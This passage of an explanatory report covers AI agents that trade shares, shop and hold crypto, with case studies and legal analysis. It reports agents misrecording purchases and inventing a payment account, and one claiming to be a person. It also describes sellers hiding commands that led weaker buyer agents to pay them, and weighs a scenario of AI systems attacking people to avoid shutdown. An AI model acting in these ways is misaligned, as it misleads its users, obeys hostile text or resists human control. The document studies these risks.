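The accounts have 150,000 customers with an average of about $1,700 each, so selling half the holdings would produce sales of around $125 million. If 15 million customers, roughly half of Robinhood's total, had such accounts, the same behaviour would produce sales of about $12.5 billion, even though no customer would have more at risk than before.

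Robinhood's choice of models could make agents more likely to sell at the same time. Customers who use its built-in agents pick a model from a short list, and one of OpenAI's cheaper models is free until the end of 2026, which gives many of them a reason to pick the same one. In experiments, language models that read the same news have tended to make similar trades.

A broker could limit selling by its customers' agents as a group. Robinhood can recognise the agents' orders because they come from separate accounts, so it could add up how much of each share the agents are selling and hold back orders above a set amount per minute. A fixed amount would be safer than a percentage of trading volume, because tying sales to volume sped up the selling in the flash crash of 2010. However, customers whose orders wait may get a worse price, and brokers have a duty to seek good terms for each customer's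 order.

Robinhood also can't see what agents are doing at other brokers. Roberts says that eToro, Public and Coinbase let customers connect agents too. A market-wide limit would require every broker to label agents' orders, much as India requires for algorithms, so that exchanges could add up those orders. The market-wide stop that Breeden raised would need the same labels to halt only the agents. Without labels, an exchange could stop the agents only by halting everyone's trading, as circuit breakers already do.

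## AI agents that buy goods or hold money outside the stock market

An AI agent that trades shares has to send its orders through a broker, which checks them, to an exchange, which can halt trading. An agent that buys shoes or sends cryptocurrency has neither safeguard. Shops don't usually check whether a customer can afford an order, and if thousands of agents make the same mistake, nobody can halt all shopping. Buyers depend on limits they set in advance and on getting their money back afterwards.

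| Payment | Checks beforehand | Halt if many agents go wrong | Getting the money back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share order through a US broker | The broker's pre-trade limits | Trading halts | Rare, since exchanges cancel only clearly mistaken trades |
| Card purchase from a shop | The card's limit, plus any cap or approval the user has set | None | A refund, or a dispute through the bank that issued the card |
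| Cryptocurrency transfer | Only the limits built into the wallet | None | Only if the recipient agrees |

### How an agent pays

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy running shoes in size 9 for no more than $120. With a saved card, the purchase takes five steps.

1. The user saves the card in a digital wallet and sets limits for the agent. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports that the two companies plan to let users cap spending, restrict the agent to certain shops and require approval.
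2. The agent compares shops and fills a basket.
3. The user approves the basket, or the wallet checks it against permission that the user gave earlier.
4. The wallet sends the shop a payment token, a code that stands in for the card number. A virtual card does a similar job. It is an extra card number that the bank can restrict to one shop or a set amount, so a thief who copies it can't spend more than that.
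5. The shop's payment provider charges the card, and the shop sends the shoes. Under OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the shop and its provider process the payment like any other.

Some systems add a signed instruction from the user. More than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal, worked with Google on a payment protocol that uses signed "Mandates", according to Bansal, Hua and colleagues' *Magentic Marketplace* (2025). Typically, the user's phone uses a secret key to compute a code, called a digital signature, from the exact text of the instruction. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the code fits the text, and the check fails if somebody changes "$120" to "$1,200". The signature proves what the user agreed to, but not that the agent understood it.

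### When the agent buys the wrong thing

Suppose the agent spends $115 on nonreturnable trail shoes when the user wanted road shoes. If the user approved that exact basket, the shop has a record of the approval and a strong case for keeping the money. If the user signed only the general instruction, the purchase still meets every condition in it, so the user's real complaint is about the agent, even though the shop has the money.

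US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50. If a cardholder sets up an agent and tells it to shop, its purchases probably don't count as unauthorised, even if it chooses badly. A bank might refund the customer anyway and take the money back from the shop, even though the shop did nothing wrong. When OpenAI introduced an earlier checkout service in 2025, it left shops to take payment, deliver the goods and handle customer support, so customers would also complain to the shop first.

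If the shop's page described trail shoes as road shoes, however, the shop should bear the loss, as it would if it had misled a person. To tell these cases apart, someone has to keep the instruction, the page the agent read and the basket it chose, but the signed instruction covers only the first.

A spending cap limits the damage without settling who was at fault, but how much it limits depends on whether it applies to each purchase or to total spending over a period. Under a cap of $120 per purchase, a malfunctioning agent could make ten $120 purchases and spend $1,200, while a cap of $150 per week would stop it after the first.

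### Products on sale in late 2026

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 for its Dots, personal agents that work on their own computers in the cloud. Before each purchase, the user sees the items, the total and the card, then approves with a face or fingerprint check, according to Perez's *ChatGPT’s new Wallet lets AI agents shop and check out for you*. Neither the agent nor the shop receives the card number, and the customer can still dispute a charge through the card company. OpenAI first offered the wallet to a limited number of US Pro subscribers. In early December it opened Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month, and those in the United States can also use the wallet, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026).

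OpenAI plans to let users approve purchases in advance, within limits on amount, category and time. OpenAI also says its newer Dots are less likely to ask for permission the user has already given, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026) reports. Both changes make the agent more convenient, but users will rely more on the limits to control what it buys.

Other companies sell similar products. In July the payments company MoonPay announced PayBox, a wallet that people can connect to Claude or ChatGPT to book flights or shop, according to Fortune's *MoonPay launches universal AI shopping wallet for non-technical Claude and ChatGPT consumers* (2026). Meta's Muse agent has more than 10 million users, and Perez reports that shopping is among their main uses of it. But DoorDash and Uber have reported few orders from agents so far. PYMNTS found that 62% of US consumers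 expect to shop with an agent at least occasionally within two years, though they may not do so.

### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

Sellers can refuse to deal with agents. Delta, United Airlines and Amazon bar them from making purchases, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026). Amazon has gone to court over the issue.

The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon told Perplexity before the launch that it would not allow this, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise the assistant and block it. In November 2025, Amazon sued under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar Californian law, which both prohibit unauthorised access to computers.

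On 9 March 2026 a district court sided with Amazon and temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from the store. In the court's view, Perplexity needed Amazon's permission even if users had given theirs (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026).

The Ninth Circuit appeals court threw out that order on 4 August. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to click, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). After examining this process, the court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers with the assistant's help. It sent the case back to the lower court, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*.

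The appeal court found only that Amazon was unlikely to win on these claims, so Amazon could still win the case. The reasoning may also fit some agents better than others. A Dot, for example, runs on a cloud computer and can sign in to websites with the user's saved passwords. A court could decide that OpenAI, which supplies that computer, is the one gaining access.

The ruling does not require Amazon to serve agents that it can recognise. This gives developers a reason to hide their agents, because an accurately labelled agent is easy to block. A regulator that wanted every agent to carry a label would probably have to stop shops from using the labels to block their competitors' agents.

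### Claude's shop

In *Project Vend*, Anthropic tested how an AI agent would run a shop. The AI safety company Andon Labs set up the small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025, with a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, ordered more and answered customers, who were Anthropic employees. It could search the web, keep notes and send messages. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and secretly acted as the wholesaler.

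Claudius lost money. It found suppliers for unusual requests and refused to sell harmful items, but customers easily talked it into discounts. It offered employees 25% off although nearly all its customers were employees, agreed to stop when someone pointed this out, and went back to discounts within days. When one customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It bought tungsten cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had invented.

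It also claimed to be a person for part of two days and promised to wear a blue blazer while delivering goods. Anthropic could not explain what triggered this.

Later in 2025, Anthropic moved the shop to Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Claudius got better tools, including a record of what it had paid for each item, and a checklist to follow before it quoted a price. Anthropic's second report, also called *Project Vend* (2025), says that weekly losses became rare. The business grew to three cities.

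Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour tripled the number of refunds and approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. When an employee proposed fixing a price in advance for onions to be bought in January, both agents agreed enthusiastically and planned to lock in 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. If onions had risen to $1 a pound, the shop would have owed the customer $140. Seymour cancelled the plan after another employee told the agents that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

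A supervisor with the same blind spots as the agent it supervises is a weak check. A fixed rule, such as a ban on contracts for later delivery, would have worked better here. Anthropic did keep one firm limit by giving Claudius no way to pay suppliers, so every purchase had to go through a person.

The improvement is hard to attribute to any one change, because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions together. Its employees had also tired of pressing for discounts. When *Wall Street Journal* reporters became the customers, they talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

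Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that by June 2026 Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, thought people could hardly run the vending machine better than the AI did. But when about 25 journalists sent requests to another Andon Labs agent at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. It had refused their requests for firearms and rejected a forged letter of authority. Resisting trickery and keeping accurate records seem to be separate skills, and an agent that spends money needs both.

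By April 2026 Andon Labs had also given an agent called Luna a shop in San Francisco, with $100,000 and a company credit card. The founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). By September the balance had fallen to $60,000. Five months' rent alone would come to $37,500, so the $40,000 drop is weak evidence about Luna's skill unless one knows which costs it includes. New shops run by people also often lose money.

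### Agents that buy from agents

Whereas Claudius dealt with people, Bansal and colleagues had agents both buy and sell in Magentic Marketplace, a simulation from Microsoft. In the larger version, 100 agents acted for customers and 300 for businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent searched for businesses, asked them questions, received offers and paid for the one it preferred.

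The study scored each purchase by what the customer gained:

gain = value × fit − price

The fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the items. For a meal that costs $20 on average, a complete order at $18 gains the customer $22 ($40 minus $18). If the customer asked for outdoor seating, a $15 order from a restaurant without it loses the customer $15, because a partial match has a fit of 0.

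GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total when the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, though the better models still beat a buyer who took the cheapest matching menu without checking the extras.

When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers had set GPT-5 to do very little reasoning, so it might have done better with more. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned.

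The agents also tended to accept the first offer. Depending on the model and the type of business, they chose the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time, and in many cases they almost never chose the third. This does no harm when the offers are equally good, but it rewards a business for replying quickly rather than for charging less, much as an exchange rewards the trader whose message arrives first. A marketplace could remove that reward by collecting offers for a minute and showing them together, like the frequent auctions proposed for shares. Waiting a minute would be a very small inconvenience for someone ordering a meal.

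Some businesses in the simulation tried to cheat by inventing awards or reviews, warning of food poisoning at rival restaurants, or hiding commands in their descriptions that told agents to choose them. These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Agents running on GPT-4o or either of two small open models often sent every payment to the business that used hidden commands. Newer models have replaced most of these weaker ones, but buyers will keep using agents of uneven quality, and a dishonest seller can profit by fooling only the weaker agents.

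Weaker agents cost their users money even when everyone is honest. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold the real belongings of 69 employees, with $100 each and no human approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel versions of the market, Anthropic secretly gave some people a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

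The employees didn't notice, and rated deals by the two models as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had tried both, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. The participants were volunteers from a single company, but the result is a problem for anyone who relies on customers to judge their own agents, because someone who approves a sale at $38 sees a reasonable price and can't know about the $65.

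### The wallet that gave everything away

In February 2026 an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away all its tokens of a memecoin, a cryptocurrency whose price depends mostly on jokes and attention. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had built the agent and let it control a wallet. A stranger on social media asked for a small donation, and the agent sent tokens worth $441,000, according to OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*. The OECD's database marks this summary as AI-generated, so its details may be unreliable. The dollar value is also rough, since selling so many tokens at once would probably have lowered their price.

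Nobody could cancel the transfer, because no bank stood in between to reverse it. The tokens were recorded on a blockchain, a shared record of who holds what, which many computers keep copies of. To move tokens, the holder signs a message with the wallet's secret key. The computers check that the signature is valid and that the wallet holds enough, then add the transfer to the record. They don't check why the holder is paying. Lobstar Wilde could use the key, so its mistaken transfer was valid, and only the recipient could have sent the tokens back.

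If lost money can't be recovered, all the protections have to be in place before the agent spends it. The simplest is to keep most of the money where the agent can't spend it. If the agent's wallet had held $500 and a person had kept the key to the rest, the same error would have cost at most $500. Some wallets can also require a second person's signature for transfers above a set amount, or hold large transfers for a day. Like a broker's pre-trade limits, these controls work only if the agent can't change them. An instruction to be careful with donations would have relied on the same model that misread the request.

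Requiring a second signature on every order is inconvenient for the owner, because an agent that trades cryptocurrency at night can't wait for one. But a gift to a stranger is rarely urgent, so a wallet could let the agent trade freely on approved exchanges and delay payments to any new address.

### Whether a machine should own money

Lobstar Wilde controlled its tokens, but the people who had provided them presumably bore the loss. Some scholars think that AI systems should eventually be able to own money. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make the best-known case for this in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024).

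Salib and Goldstein consider future AI systems that are very capable and have lasting goals of their own. People could defeat such a system's goals by switching it off or retraining it, so the system may want to attack first, and people who expect this have a reason to act even sooner. Both sides would be better off at peace, but neither can trust the other. Salib and Goldstein propose to change this by giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, so that they could sell their work and keep what they earned. Both sides would gain from each trade, and an attack would end the trading.

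Property matters here because a promise to pay is worthless to a system that can't keep the payment. The effect also depends on how the gains compare. Suppose a successful attack is worth 10 to an AI system, once, and peaceful trade is worth 3 a year. If each year's gain counts for a fraction d of the gain the year before, trade is worth this in total:

3 / (1 − d)

That is more than 10 if d is above 0.7, so even a fairly impatient system would keep the peace. If the system had no rights, peace might be worth only 0.5 a year to it, and it would keep the peace only if d were above 0.95.

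The same calculation also shows the argument's weakest point. Money buys computing power, human helpers and political influence, which could make an attack more likely to succeed. If wealth raised the value of an attack from 10 to 60, d would again have to be above 0.95, and the rights would have achieved nothing. Anthropic's first report on Claudius raised a related worry, that more autonomous systems may have reason to acquire resources without human oversight. Supporters can reply that the law could tax or cap what a machine owns. But such limits also reduce what the machine gains from peace, and a rich enough system could lobby against them.

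Another objection is that nobody would answer for the losses. Suppose an AI system that owns $1,000 causes $500,000 of damage. The victims can recover only $1,000, and a court can't send the system to prison. A developer might even set up such a system to avoid being sued. Companies with few assets create a similar problem, which the law reduces by making some of them carry insurance and by holding directors responsible for certain offences. Compulsory insurance could work for machines too, and an AI system with savings would at least have something to lose. But an insurer would have to estimate how often the system causes harm, which is difficult when its behaviour can change with the next update.

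On balance, the case for giving AI agents property rights is worth taking seriously for systems that really pursue their own goals over years, but it is a weak reason to loosen the limits on today's shopping agents. A Dot that buys shoes is spending its user's money for the user's purposes. Letting it own the money would give it no clear reason to shop better and would leave the user with nobody to complain to.

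### What the law allows

An AI system is not a legal person in the United States, so it can't own money or be sued. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that expressly rule out legal personhood for AI. But an AI agent can still make a contract that binds the person or company using it. Under a model law that most states have adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed it.

At Andon Labs' shop, an AI agent called Luna picked the staff, but Andon Labs employs them and guarantees their pay. The company's founders signed the lease. If Luna orders too many candles, the supplier can pursue Andon Labs for payment.

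With cryptocurrency, whoever has the key controls the money, regardless of who legally owns it. *The AI Agent Revolution in Crypto* (Fodouop and Ndiaye, 2025) describes an agent called Terminal of Truths, which had its own wallet and social media account. People sent it tokens, it promoted them, and their price rose sharply. The paper credits the gains to the agent "or its owner", but legally only the owner could have had them.

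The ordinary law of agency, which makes an employer answer for an employee, fits software poorly. The threat of losing a job or going to prison can deter an employee, but an AI agent may not respond to it. Fraud usually requires intent, which is hard to attribute to a program. An agent can also create further agents, until nobody can tell which person started the chain. Some programs on a blockchain have no owner at all. In 2024 a US appeal court held that certain unalterable programs of this kind were not anyone's property, so the Treasury could not impose sanctions on them.

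Fodouop and Ndiaye recommend that regulators start by making it possible to identify each agent and the person responsible for it, while protecting the privacy of people who use blockchains. This would help the victims of an agent whose owner wants to stay hidden, though it would not have recovered Lobstar Wilde's tokens, because its builder was already publicly known.
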